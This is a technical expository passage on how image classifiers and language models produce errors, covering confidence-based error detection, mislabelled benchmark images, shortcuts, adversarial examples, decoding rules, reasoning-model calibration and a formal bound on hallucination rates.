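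Shin and Kim then designed a method to find what confidence misses. Their Vision Transformer has 768 numbers in its last hidden state, and confidence reduces them to one. The method works in four steps:

1. It collects the last hidden states of training images that the network labelled correctly.
2. It removes the 512 directions in which these vary most, since they mainly separate the categories and the confidence already reflects them.
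3. It measures how far the remainder of a new image's hidden state is from those of correctly labelled training images in the predicted category.
4. It combines this distance with the confidence, giving most of the weight to confidence.

The distance alone detected errors with an AUROC of about 0.75 on Vision Transformers, but only 0.55 to 0.57 on two networks trained on CIFAR-100. Most of the errors it detects also have low confidence, and combining it with confidence improved the AUROC by only 0.001 to 0.009 on the three networks. The improvement was largest for networks whose confidence was a poor predictor of errors, and on naturally unusual pictures rather than digitally corrupted ones. Perez-Lebel and colleagues similarly found that hidden states add information on ImageNet-R but little on ordinary photographs.

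Detectors trained on examples of errors can find errors more effectively than plain confidence. *ViLU* (2025) tested several on CLIP, a model that labels a picture by matching it with short descriptions. The trained detectors outperformed confidence on 13 collections of labelled images, but one of them lost its advantage on large collections of captioned pictures.

### Errors that turn out to be correct

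Some confident errors are correct labels that the test set counts as wrong. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) examined every apparent mistake that a Vision Transformer with three billion weights made on 20,000 ImageNet photographs. Many of these photographs show more than one object, so an earlier team had listed additional acceptable labels for them. The network still gave 676 labels that were not on the list.

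A panel of five researchers reviewed them. In one photograph, the network had labelled a yellow car "taxi cab", though it had no obvious taxi markings. The panel identified the city from a bridge in the background, found pictures of its taxis with the same model of car and style of licence plate, and accepted the label. Another photograph showed what the panel considered an unbaked bagel. The official label was "dough", and the network's was "bagel".

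For 298 of the network's 676 labels, the panel judged that the label was correct or unclear, or that the official label was wrong. This left 378 mistakes and raised the network's measured accuracy from 96.3% to 97.9%. The label "taxi cab" was now counted as right, although the network's weights, hidden states and logits for that picture had not changed. The review could only raise the measured accuracy, because the panel did not check photographs where the network's label matched the official one. If both were wrong, the network's label still counts as correct.

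Vasudevan and colleagues also found 797 photographs that appear, pixel for pixel, in both the training set and the test set with different official labels. Many show more than one object, or an animal that is hard to identify, such as one of two similar dog breeds. A network with fixed weights gives both copies the same label, so it must be wrong about at least one of them if only the official label counts.

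Such disputes also affect measurements of error detection. If a network is confident and correct but the test set marks it wrong, the AUROC of its confidence goes down, although no detector should have flagged the network's answer.

Of the 378 remaining mistakes, the panel rated 41% as major, meaning that a person who understood the categories would find them obviously wrong. Most of the 378 were confusions between similar things, such as two breeds of dog. The panel attributed 14% to spurious correlations, where the network's label matched the surroundings or another misleading cue instead of the object.

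### Shortcuts that usually work

One of those major mistakes was a photograph of a hammer standing upright outdoors, which the network labelled "shovel". Vasudevan and colleagues found the ten training images whose hidden states were closest to the photograph's, and all ten showed shovels standing upright outdoors. No other hammer in the test set was upright or outdoors. They found a similar pattern in other major mistakes of this kind. Another photograph showed a desk with a monitor and a mouse, and the network labelled it "desktop computer" although the computer was not in the picture.

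A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in most pictures but isn't part of what the label means. An upright position outdoors would help a network recognise shovels, but the same cue could lead it to label the hammer a shovel with high confidence. The similar hidden states make this explanation plausible but do not prove it. One could test it directly by moving the hammer to an indoor background and seeing whether the label changes.

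Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, edited photographs to study how image classifiers use fine detail. They compared an ordinary 50-layer network with a robust one, trained to withstand small, deliberate changes to its input and therefore less dependent on fine detail. Of 50,000 ImageNet photographs, the ordinary network alone labelled 5,002 correctly, and the robust network alone labelled 2,140 correctly. They then blurred the photographs to remove fine detail. With strong blurring, the ordinary network still labelled only 24% of the 5,002 correctly. With milder blurring, it correctly labelled 32% of the 2,140 it had previously got wrong. Fine detail apparently helps the network label some photographs correctly and causes errors on others.

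Part of the recovery in the second group follows from how Zhang and colleagues selected it. Every label was wrong at the start, so an edit that changed labels could raise accuracy but not lower it. In a further test, cropping 2% from the edges removed 738 photographs from the group but added 873 others. Zhang and colleagues describe these errors as often highly confident, yet the ordinary network's average confidence in them was only 0.52. Many may be close to a decision boundary, where a small edit could change the label.

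### Adversarial images: features or bugs

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, to make a network mislabel it. The change can be tiny because it is spread over many pixels. Suppose 10,000 pixel values in a bird photograph each have a weight of 0.02 or −0.02 in the logit. If each value, on a scale from 0 to 1, is changed by 0.03 in the direction that lowers the logit, the logit falls by 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.03, or 6. A logit of 1.4 becomes −4.6, and the probability of "bird" drops from 0.80 to 0.01, so the network now outputs "no bird" with a confidence of 0.99.

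Researchers had mostly regarded such errors as malfunctions, caused for example by too little training data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that many come from patterns that help the network label ordinary pictures correctly. They define a feature as a function $f$ that assigns a number to each picture $x$. With two categories, written as $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

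$$E[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0$$

A useful feature is robust if it stays useful after the worst small change $\delta$ an attacker could make, and non-robust otherwise. Standard training does not distinguish the two, because it rewards anything that predicts the label.

Their main experiment used CIFAR-10. They altered each training picture until a standard network classified it as another category, then recorded that category as the correct label. A picture anyone would recognise as a dog might now have the label "cat". They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on unaltered ones. When they chose the new categories at random, the network labelled 63.3% of the test pictures correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. In a stricter version, they gave all pictures in a category the same new label, so that a network relying on their visible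 content would get unaltered pictures wrong. Accuracy was still 43.7%. The alterations must have contained patterns that also occur in real pictures of the new category.

The stricter version is better evidence because, in the random version, faint traces of visible features can get into the altered pictures. Goh (2019) calculated in *Robust Feature Leakage* that these traces could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy.

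Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, replied that some adversarial images contain no such patterns. Nakkiran altered pictures to fool one network while ten others still labelled them correctly. The alterations fooled the target 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, whereas standard alterations fooled a new network 52.1% of the time. Nakkiran then repeated the stricter experiment with these pictures. The alterations exploited a quirk of the first network and contained nothing that helped the new one classify real pictures. The new network learned to link the altered pictures' visible content with the wrong labels, so it labelled only 2.5% of ordinary pictures correctly.

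In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accepted this result. They said they had claimed that fixing bugs would not be enough to prevent adversarial errors, because useful but fragile features would remain, and not that bugs could never cause such errors. They compared relying on these features to relying on an image's background. A moderately accurate network might associate green backgrounds with frogs, and so label a picture of another animal on grass "frog".

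*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) questions how much the non-robust features reveal about the images. Li and colleagues trained networks on images that contained only these features. With ordinary labelled training, the networks reached 65% of the accuracy that the same method achieved on natural images. With two methods that learn without labels, the corresponding figures were 7% and 14%. The paper concludes that the features are shortcuts specific to one way of training. Even so, a shortcut that produces correct labels in a standard classifier can also produce its errors.

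Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, estimated how common each kind is. They trained four more copies of a CIFAR-10 network from different random starting weights. If an alteration made the original network misclassify an image but hardly affected the copies' outputs, they counted it as a bug. By their loosest criterion, bugs made up 64% of successful attacks with the smallest alterations they tested, but only 0.2% with alterations eight times as large. Stronger attacks of the standard type therefore almost always use features that other networks have learned too.

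### What errors share with correct labels

The same procedure produces right and wrong labels in all of these cases, even the adversarial ones, where the attacker changes only the picture. Many right and wrong labels also depend on the same features. This fits the same-pathway reading, but the experiments altered pictures or training data and did not switch off any part of a network. The network could still use different neurons for two pictures that share a feature.

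As a group, errors differ from correct labels inside the network. They have lower confidence, and on some networks their hidden states are further from those of correctly labelled training images. The view that errors leave no internal trace is therefore false of image classifiers in general, although it may be true of particular errors. Shin and Kim point out that their method cannot detect a confident error if the picture's hidden state is typical of the wrong category. The hammer among the shovels may be such an error, and a detector would need some other difference to find it.

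Running a network again on altered copies of an image can reveal some errors that look confident in a single run. Crawford and colleagues applied random crops, small rotations and colour changes to adversarial images. The network then correctly labelled about 86% of the images designed to exploit bugs, but still gave the wrong label to 95% of the standard adversarial images, which mostly exploit useful features.

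## How a language model turns scores into text

A language model runs once for each token of its answer, whereas an image classifier runs once for each photograph and outputs one label. Each token the language model produces becomes part of the input to its next run, so the decoding rule affects later computations as well as the current token.

### One generation step

Suppose the prompt is "The capital of Australia is". The network's attention layers combine information from different positions in the text, so the hidden state at "is" can reflect the earlier words "capital" and "Australia". Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, explain that every token $i$ in the vocabulary has its own list of weights $w_i$ and a constant $b_i$. Its logit is a weighted sum of the numbers in the final hidden state $h$ at "is":

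$$z_i = w_i \cdot h + b_i$$

The weights for "Canberra" are the same for every prompt. Its logit is high after "The capital of Australia is" and low after "The capital of France is" because the hidden state differs.

To keep the example small, suppose only three tokens are possible, with logits of 1.79 for "Canberra", 1.10 for "Sydney" and 0 for "Melbourne". Their exponentials are about 6, 3 and 1, so softmax gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The decoding rule picks one of the three tokens, and the loop repeats with that token added to the text. It stops when the rule picks a special end token or the answer reaches a length limit.

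### Decoding rules

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. In this example it outputs "Canberra" every time, so it is always right.

Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. The program generates a number between 0 and 1 and outputs "Canberra" if the number is below 0.6, "Sydney" if it is between 0.6 and 0.9, and "Melbourne" if it is higher. Over many draws, about 40% of the answers are wrong. The numbers come from a deterministic algorithm that imitates chance, so restarting it from the same point gives the same draws.

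Temperature adjusts the probabilities before the draw by dividing every logit by $T$, as Guo and colleagues did with image classifiers. That never changed an image's label, but with sampling it changes how often each token comes out. Since $e^{z/T}$ equals $(e^z)^{1/T}$, the new probabilities follow directly from the old ones:

$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

At a temperature of 0.5, the formula squares each probability, which gives 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01. Dividing these by their total of 0.46 gives about 0.78 for "Canberra", 0.20 for "Sydney" and 0.02 for "Melbourne". A temperature of 2 instead gives about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. As the temperature approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches one. A temperature of zero would mean dividing by zero, so programs usually treat that setting as greedy or nearly greedy decoding.

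Many programs also truncate the list of tokens before they sample. Softmax gives every token in the vocabulary some probability, including tens of thousands that make no sense in context. *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) explains that drawing from this "unreliable tail" can make text incoherent. Top-k truncation keeps the $k$ most probable tokens, sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. With $k = 2$, "Melbourne" drops out, leaving "Canberra" with 0.67 and "Sydney" with 0.33.

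Top-p truncation, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. With $p = 0.8$ it keeps the same two cities, but with $p = 0.5$ it keeps only "Canberra". *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced this method after finding that plain sampling produced text less probable than human writing, while top-k sampling produced text that was too probable. Top-p keeps between one and about a thousand tokens, depending on how concentrated the probabilities are.

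Truncation compares a probability with a cut-off, like the threshold in a bird detector. No step in the loop checks whether "Canberra" is the correct answer. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson et al., 2023) proved that discarding tokens below some probability can guarantee that every remaining token has a "true probability" above zero. This "true probability" is how likely the token is in text written by people. Some people write that Sydney is the capital of Australia, so "Sydney" can have a true probability above zero.

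### Errors of the draw and errors of the distribution

Now suppose that another model gives "Sydney" 0.6, "Canberra" 0.3 and "Melbourne" 0.1. The same decoding rules produce very different results.

| Decoding rule | Wrong answers if "Canberra" has 0.6 | Wrong answers if "Sydney" has 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0% | 100% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 22% | 80% |
| Temperature 1 | 40% | 70% |
| Temperature 1, top two tokens only | 33% | 67% |
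| Temperature 2 | 53% | 67% |

An error of the draw occurs when the right answer is the most probable but the program draws another. An error of the distribution occurs when a wrong answer is the most probable. Lowering the temperature reduces errors of the draw but makes the second model wrong more often. Taking the most common of 101 sampled answers would almost always give "Canberra" with the first model and "Sydney" with the second. Von Csefalvay's explanation of hallucination as randomness therefore fits only errors of the draw.

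The distinction also affects whether errors can be detected from the model's internal states. Suppose the first model answers the same prompt twice. The random number is 0.25 on the first run and 0.72 on the second, so the answers are "Canberra" and "Sydney". The two runs have the same hidden states, logits and probabilities until the random number is drawn. No probe on those hidden states could distinguish the right answer from the wrong one, because the difference comes from the random draw, which happens outside the network.

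A probe could still detect that this prompt is riskier than one where the top token has a probability of 0.99. It might also pick up the error one step later, when "Sydney" is part of the text and the hidden states of the two runs differ. A probing experiment's result can therefore depend on whether researchers save the hidden state before or after the answer. With an error of the distribution, the logits favour the wrong city, and only experiments can show whether the hidden states also contain a sign of the mistake.

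Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, looked for both kinds of error in sixteen language models, using three sets of mathematics problems and one of science questions. Each model wrote out its reasoning before answering. At every sixteenth token, the researchers restarted the model from that point 16 times and counted the final answers to estimate roughly how probable each answer was at that stage. They call a wrong answer a "stochastic miss" if the right answer was the most probable at the end, which makes it an error of the draw. They call it "never discovered" if the right answer was not the most probable at any stage, which makes it an error of the distribution throughout.

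Models with similar accuracy had quite different mixtures of these errors. Raising the temperature spread the probability over more answers, but accuracy changed differently across models. The table above suggests one reason: a higher temperature lowers accuracy when the right answer has the highest probability, and can slightly raise it when a wrong answer does.

Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues also describe an "escape", in which the right answer leads at first but not at the end. An unlucky draw early in the reasoning could cause this. For example, if the model happens to write "Sydney, the seat of government", "Sydney" may become the most probable answer to the original question. Whether this counts as an error of the draw or of the distribution therefore depends on when one measures the probabilities.

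### Where the comparison with images weakens

A prompt usually has many acceptable continuations, unlike the question of whether a photograph contains a bird, which has one correct answer. After "What is two plus two?", the tokens "Four", "The" and "It" can all begin a correct answer. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $9.5 \times 10^{93}$ sequences of 20 tokens. Nobody can list the correct ones in advance, so a grader has to judge what the finished text means. Images have this problem only on a small scale, as with the ImageNet photographs that had a few acceptable labels each.

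The probability of a claim is also spread over its wordings. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "computer" and "PC", which compete for probability although they can mean the same thing. Suppose a story makes clear that someone wrote a letter on a computer, and a model asked what they used gives "typewriter" 0.35, "computer" 0.30, "PC" 0.25 and everything else 0.10. Greedy decoding outputs "typewriter", although the correct meaning has a total probability of 0.55. The error is therefore in the distribution only if each wording is counted separately. Some measures of uncertainty, such as semantic entropy, group answers by meaning first for this reason.

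*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that this competition cannot change a multiple-choice answer when the strings outside the list of options have less total probability than the gap between the top two options. If the only options are "typewriter" and "computer", the gap is 0.05 and the other strings have 0.35 in total. Some of that 0.35 belongs to "PC", and adding it to "computer" would reverse the result. If the other strings had less than 0.05 in total, adding all of it to "computer" would still leave "typewriter" ahead.

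Even when a model must give a short answer, the most probable alternatives to the token it chose may not be rival answers. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) had language models judge whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it, is conflicting or is insufficient. In one test, the judge had to give its verdict as a single letter. The most probable alternatives to the letter it chose were punctuation marks and fragments of further text, and each of the other three letters had a probability below one in ten billion. The probabilities mostly reflected the form of the reply, so they gave little information about which other verdicts were plausible.

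Generating text also differs from classifying images because each output changes the next input. If a bird detector mislabels one photograph, the mistake doesn't affect how it processes the next. Once a language model has drawn "Sydney", it continues the text "The capital of Australia is Sydney", and a sentence about the parliament buildings in Sydney may be more probable than a correction. One bad draw can therefore lead to a paragraph of false statements, each a sensible continuation of the one before. But Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues also found responses in which the most probable answer was wrong at the start and right by the end.

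### The probability of a token and the probability of truth

The bird detector's training labels record whether each picture contains a bird, which is also what its users want to know. A language model, in its first stage of training, instead learns to predict the next token of existing text. If 30% of the passages that begin the same way continue with "Sydney", a perfect model of text would give "Sydney" a probability of 0.3. That would accurately estimate what people write, but the probability that Sydney is the capital of Australia would still be zero. After "Many tourists wrongly believe that the capital of Australia is", a good model should make "Sydney" the most probable token.

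The proof that hidden states add nothing to a perfect score therefore does not apply here, because a token's probability does not estimate whether the output is correct. Even if a language model predicted text perfectly, its hidden states could contain information about truth that its token probabilities lack. For instance, a network can more easily predict how a sceptical reader would reply to "The capital of Australia is Sydney" if it also represents the sentence as false. The training objective allows this information but does not guarantee it.

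*Cherry-pick Override* offers some behavioural evidence that a model's output can omit information available to it. The study included 150 claims with evidence on both sides, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra labelled 44 of them simply supported or refuted. When the researchers gave it the same evidence in a new conversation and asked whether there was material on both sides, it answered yes for 29 of the 44 and quoted a passage from each side. It answered yes for only 7.5% of the claims it had correctly judged one-sided. The model could therefore find the conflict when asked, but this does not show that its hidden states represented the conflict while it was writing the original verdict.

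Token probabilities still contain some information about truth, presumably because much of what people write is true. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to four models that answered without writing out any reasoning. The probability of the chosen option's letter separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80. This format favours token probabilities because each option has a fixed letter, so probability is not split among different wordings of the same answer. The values are still lower than the 0.87 to 0.97 that Hendrycks and Gimpel found for image classifiers, although the tasks are too different for a strict comparison.

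### Fraser's argument and training on graded answers

In *How to outwit generative AI*, Colin Fraser uses the difference in training to object more broadly to comparing language models with classifiers. He points out that a bird detector decides whether a picture contains a bird both in training and in use. In training, a language model receives a text with its ending hidden, and the hidden ending is the right answer. When a user types "hello", the model processes it as another text with a missing ending, but nobody has removed anything, so in Fraser's view there is no correct next token.

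Fraser is right that there is no hidden ending to predict when a model is in use. A reply can still be right or wrong, since one can check "Canberra" in an atlas. But the argument does show that a false answer is not a failed prediction in the sense used during training, because there is no original text to compare it with. To test whether a deployed model is calibrated, one has to compare its probabilities with facts about the world instead of with the next word of a text.

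Fraser also notes that companies keep training their models after the first stage, often on ratings from people who read the responses. He describes the result as a compromise between the next word in existing text and the word most likely to please the raters. This makes the target more subjective and strengthens the objection, because a rater may prefer a fluent false answer to an awkward true one.

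Training on automatically graded answers is harder to reconcile with Fraser's contrast. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) describes a common version for tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the result. The model generates several responses to the same prompt, and the program grades each one 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is not. Training then compares each grade with the group's average. Suppose a model answers the question about Australia eight times and says "Canberra" five times. The average is 0.625, so the correct responses are 0.375 above it and the wrong ones are 0.625 below it. Training makes the tokens in the correct responses more probable and those in the wrong responses less probable.

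In this kind of training, the model continues a prompt with its own tokens, as it will in use. There is no hidden text to match, and the result is right or wrong as a matter of fact. The comparison with the bird detector holds again for tasks like these.

Graded training can correct an error of the distribution only if the right answer turns up in some of the draws. If all eight responses are wrong, every grade equals the average, and the grades give no direction for improvement. This happens in about 6% of groups of eight when "Canberra" has a probability of 0.3, and in 92% when its probability is 0.01.

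It also requires a grader, and no program can check every claim in a biography or a piece of legal advice. Consistent with this, *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) found that models trained to reason were more accurate and better calibrated than ordinary chat models on reasoning tasks. On factual questions, calibration improved less consistently, and the openly available reasoning models answered "I don't know" much less often. The study compared finished models, some of which had learned by imitating a stronger model's reasoning, so it cannot isolate the effect of graded answers. Fraser's argument remains strongest for open-ended conversation and weakest for questions with checkable answers.

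### Why a near-certain answer can change between runs

A reasoning model writes a chain of intermediate steps before its final answer. The probability of the final answer then has two possible meanings. One is the probability of the answer given the question and the particular chain that the model has just written. The other is the probability of the answer given the question alone, which takes every possible chain into account. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain*, relate them with a formula, where $q$ is the question, $r$ a chain of reasoning and $a$ an answer:

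$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_r P(r \mid q)\,P(a \mid q, r)$$

Suppose that 60% of a model's chains end with "so the capital must be Canberra", 30% with "so the capital must be Sydney" and 10% with "so the capital must be Melbourne". After any of these sentences, the model repeats the same city as its final answer with probability 0.999. Each run therefore ends with near-certainty, but only about 60% of runs are correct. The uncertainty lies in which chain the model generates, and that is settled before the final token. There are too many possible chains to sum over, so researchers estimate $P(a \mid q)$ by running the model repeatedly and counting the answers.

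*Cherry-pick Override* measured the probability of the final verdict for gpt-oss-120b, a model with downloadable weights that wrote its reasoning before each verdict. Over 279 responses, the median probability was 1.000 and the lowest was 0.99998. It also ran the same prompts with the same model on another company's servers, using greedy decoding both times. The verdicts differed between the two runs in 22% of cases, even though the measured probabilities were all close to 1.

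Greedy decoding makes no random draws, so the disagreement must have come from how the two services ran the model. Hydari and Iqbal explain that the way a server groups requests and rounds numbers can slightly change the probabilities. If two tokens are almost tied early in the reasoning, this can reverse their order, and the model then continues its reasoning from a different token. *Cherry-pick Override* did not identify the cause and compared only one model on two services.

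Other studies repeated identical requests. *Route-Verify-Vote* (2026) ran a fixed reasoning procedure 16 times on each of 1,000 questions and got the same answer every time on only 457 of them. For 201 questions where the vote had been fairly close, another 16 runs changed the most common answer in 33 cases. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro compared pairs of chatbot responses ten times at a temperature of zero and gave the same verdict every time for 80% of the pairs. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 assessed 774 reports by AI agents eight times each and gave the same verdict every time for 91% of them. These rates depend on how difficult the cases are and how many runs there are, since each additional run is another chance to disagree.

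The final probability is so high partly because the model has often written the answer already. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) tested five reasoning models and found that they produced 41% to 52% of their reasoning tokens after first reaching their final answer. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) observed the effect by asking GPT-4o which of two texts was better, either directly or after writing an explanation. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average standard deviation of its verdict probabilities was 0.065 without an explanation and 0.002 with one.

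Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, tested this explanation by editing the reasoning of a model that answers questions about images. They selected 3,900 cases in which the reasoning mentioned the final answer, replaced each mention with a mask, and recalculated the probability of the same answer. They then measured how well this probability ranked right answers above wrong ones, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect.

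| Text before the final answer | Ranking quality |
|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.498 |
| Full reasoning | 0.141 |
| Reasoning with the answer masked | 0.475 |
| Reasoning with the same number of random tokens masked | 0.210 |

Masking the answer restored most of the lost information, while masking random tokens restored little. The answers were identical in the three conditions with reasoning, so a change in accuracy cannot explain the difference. In the unmasked reasoning, the probability mainly reflected whether the answer agreed with what the model had already written, and it rose at almost the same rate for right and wrong answers.

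Agreement between runs can retain information that the final probability loses. On a set of visual mathematics problems, Welch and colleagues compared an ordinary model with a version trained to reason. Accuracy rose from 64% to 80%. The ranking quality of the answer's probability fell from 0.43 to 0.01, while that of agreement across ten runs rose from 0.35 to 0.77. But on photographs of cat and dog breeds, where reasoning slightly reduced accuracy, the ranking quality of agreement fell from 0.53 to 0.22. Agreement also cannot reveal an error in the model's distribution that recurs in every run.

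Finlay and colleagues also distinguish the chance that a model will solve a problem from the chance that a particular answer is correct. In the Australia example, the chance of success before any reasoning is about 0.6. After a chain of reasoning that ends in "Sydney", the chance that the answer is correct is zero, yet the model gives the final token a probability of 0.999. Finlay and colleagues therefore train models to state one confidence before reasoning and another after answering.

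All runs start from the same hidden states, so any internal difference between successful and unsuccessful runs can appear only after the chains diverge, but it could appear well before the final answer. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) restarted models from partial chains and found that some had settled on a wrong answer very early in their reasoning.

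## How errors in generated text follow from errors in classification

A model can answer the same question differently each time because it spreads its probability over several answers. In May 2025 the OpenAI researcher Adam Kalai and three co-authors asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available language model, for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong, as Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

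The trial opens *Why language models hallucinate*, in which Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang prove that a model trained to match text should make errors like these even if the text contains none. Their proof is a reduction, an argument that one task is at least as hard as another. Here, generating only valid text is at least as hard as telling valid text from errors, so a model whose probabilities can't separate the two will also generate errors. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, gives the same bound. It replaces the birthday question with one about what "PGGB" stands for, to which ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek each gave a different wrong answer.

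### Turning a generator into a classifier

The proof starts from a finite set of plausible strings, such as sentences or documents. As in Horokh and Rizzo's lecture notes, each string belongs either to the valid strings $V$ or to the errors $E$. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of string $x$ in the source of the training text, and $\hat p(x)$ the probability that the model generates it, which is the product of its token probabilities. The proof assumes that the source contains no errors, so $p(E) = 0$. The model's error rate is the total probability it gives to errors:

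$$\text{err} = \hat p(E)$$

In the classification task, called Is-It-Valid, a classifier decides whether a given string is valid. Half of the test strings come from the source of the training text and are therefore valid. The other half are errors, drawn from the set $E$ so that each is equally likely. The paper's examples of errors include "Greatings", "There are 3 L's in SPELL" and a wrong birthday.

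Any language model can serve as a classifier for this task by labeling a string "valid" if $\hat p(x) > 1/|E|$ and "error" otherwise, where $|E|$ is the number of strings in $E$. The threshold is the probability each error would have if the model spread all its probability evenly over the errors. The share of wrong labels is $\text{err}_{iiv}$. This is the same operation as thresholding a bird detector's score, but it takes place only in the proof, and a chatbot does not run this classifier before it answers.

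### The bound and why it holds

The theorem relates the two error rates:

$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{iiv} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $|V|$ is the number of valid strings. Let $A$ be the set of strings above the threshold. Then $\delta = |\hat p(A) - p(A)|$, the gap between the total probability the model gives those strings and their total probability in the source. It measures a weak form of miscalibration because it compares totals at only one threshold.

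One of the two kinds of mistake the classifier can make is to label an error "valid" because the model generates it with a probability above the threshold, $1/|E|$. Each error makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the test, so the mistake adds that much to $\text{err}_{iiv}$. The string adds its full probability to $\text{err}$, which is more than twice as much.

The classifier also labels a valid string "error" if the string's probability under the model is not above the threshold. Let $B$ be the set of all strings at or below the threshold. The source gives $B$ a total probability of $p(B)$, all of it on valid strings, so these mistakes add $p(B)/2$ to $\text{err}_{iiv}$. The model gives $B$ a total probability of at least $p(B) - \delta$. At most $|V|/|E|$ of this is on valid strings, since there are at most $|V|$ of them in $B$ and each has a probability of at most $1/|E|$. The rest, at least $p(B)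 - \delta - |V|/|E|$, is on errors. Adding the two parts gives the bound.

### Guessing a birthday

Suppose the training text never mentions a certain person, and the model gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. One date is valid and 364 are errors, so the threshold is 1/364. Every date falls just below it, and the classifier labels them all "error". It is right about the wrong dates, which make up half the test, and wrong about the true date, which makes up the other half. Therefore $\text{err}_{iiv} = 1/2$. No string is above the threshold, so $\delta = 0$, and the bound is

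$$\text{err} \ge 2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{364} - 0 \approx 0.99725$$

The actual error rate is 364/365, or about 0.99726.

The bound is rarely this close. The table compares the uniform guesser with two other models facing the same question.

| Probabilities | $\text{err}_{iiv}$ | $\delta$ | Bound | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/365 on every date | 0.5 | 0 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
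| 0.5 on the true date, the rest spread evenly | 0 | 0.5 | below 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 on one wrong date, the rest spread evenly | 0.501 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9997 |

The model in the last row is almost always wrong, but the theorem guarantees only that its error rate is at least 10%, because overconfidence makes $\delta$ large. The theorem therefore better explains a model that guesses many different dates than one that insists on a single wrong date. DeepSeek's three answers look more like guesses across many dates, but three samples are little evidence about a distribution over 365 dates, and a chatbot has also had further training.

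### Why pretraining tends to keep δ small

The loss in pretraining, the first stage of training, is the average of $-\log \hat p(x)$ over strings from the source. Suppose one multiplied the probability of every string above the threshold by a factor $s$, then rescaled all the probabilities to sum to one. At $s = 1$, the loss changes with $s$ at the rate

$$\frac{dL}{ds} = \hat p(A) - p(A)$$

The size of this slope is $\delta$. If the strings above the threshold have a total probability of 0.9 in the model but 0.7 in the source, the slope is 0.2, and making those strings slightly less probable would lower the loss. A model at a minimum of the loss must therefore have $\delta = 0$, if its weights allow this kind of adjustment.

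The theorem concerns models meant to match the source of their training text, not just the training examples. It does not cover a program that only repeats training strings. Such a program would make no errors, but it would give zero probability to valid strings it had not seen, so its loss on new text from the same source would be infinite.

### Facts that appear once

How often a model has to guess depends on how much of the source is missing from its training sample. In 1953, I. J. Good published Alan Turing's method for estimating this from the fraction of the sample made up of items that appear only once. Suppose a sample contains ten birthday statements: four about Ann, three about Ben and one each about Carl, Dina and Eve. Three of the ten statements concern someone who appears only once, so the estimated chance that the next statement concerns somebody new is 30%.

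*Why language models hallucinate* applies this estimate to arbitrary facts, meaning facts that follow no pattern, so that knowing some of them doesn't help with the others. Let $N$ be the number of training examples and $sr$ the share of them whose question appears exactly once with an answer. With a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{err} \ge sr - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta$$

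where $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$. Take 100 million birthday statements, 20% of them about people who appear once, and a model with $\delta = 0$. The second term is 0.005 and the third is 0.015, so the model's error rate is at least 18%. With only 10,000 statements the third term would be 0.90 and the bound would be useless. The paper also describes a calibrated model whose error rate would be at most about 20% in the larger case, so the lower bound could not be much higher.

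A model must guess the birthdays of people who never appear in its training data, and the number of people who appear once is only used to estimate how common those unseen people are. The errors need not concern people who appear once, because a model could memorize Carl's birthday from a single statement.

The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* proves the result by treating an unseen person's birthday as if it were chosen at random after training, which is possible because that birthday has no influence on training. Suppose the classifier labels $k$ of the 365 dates "valid". The chance that it mislabels the true date is $1 - k/365$, and the chance that it mislabels a random wrong date is $k/365$ on average. Each kind of date makes up half the test, so the expected error rate for unseen people is 1/2 for any $k$, whatever the training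 method.

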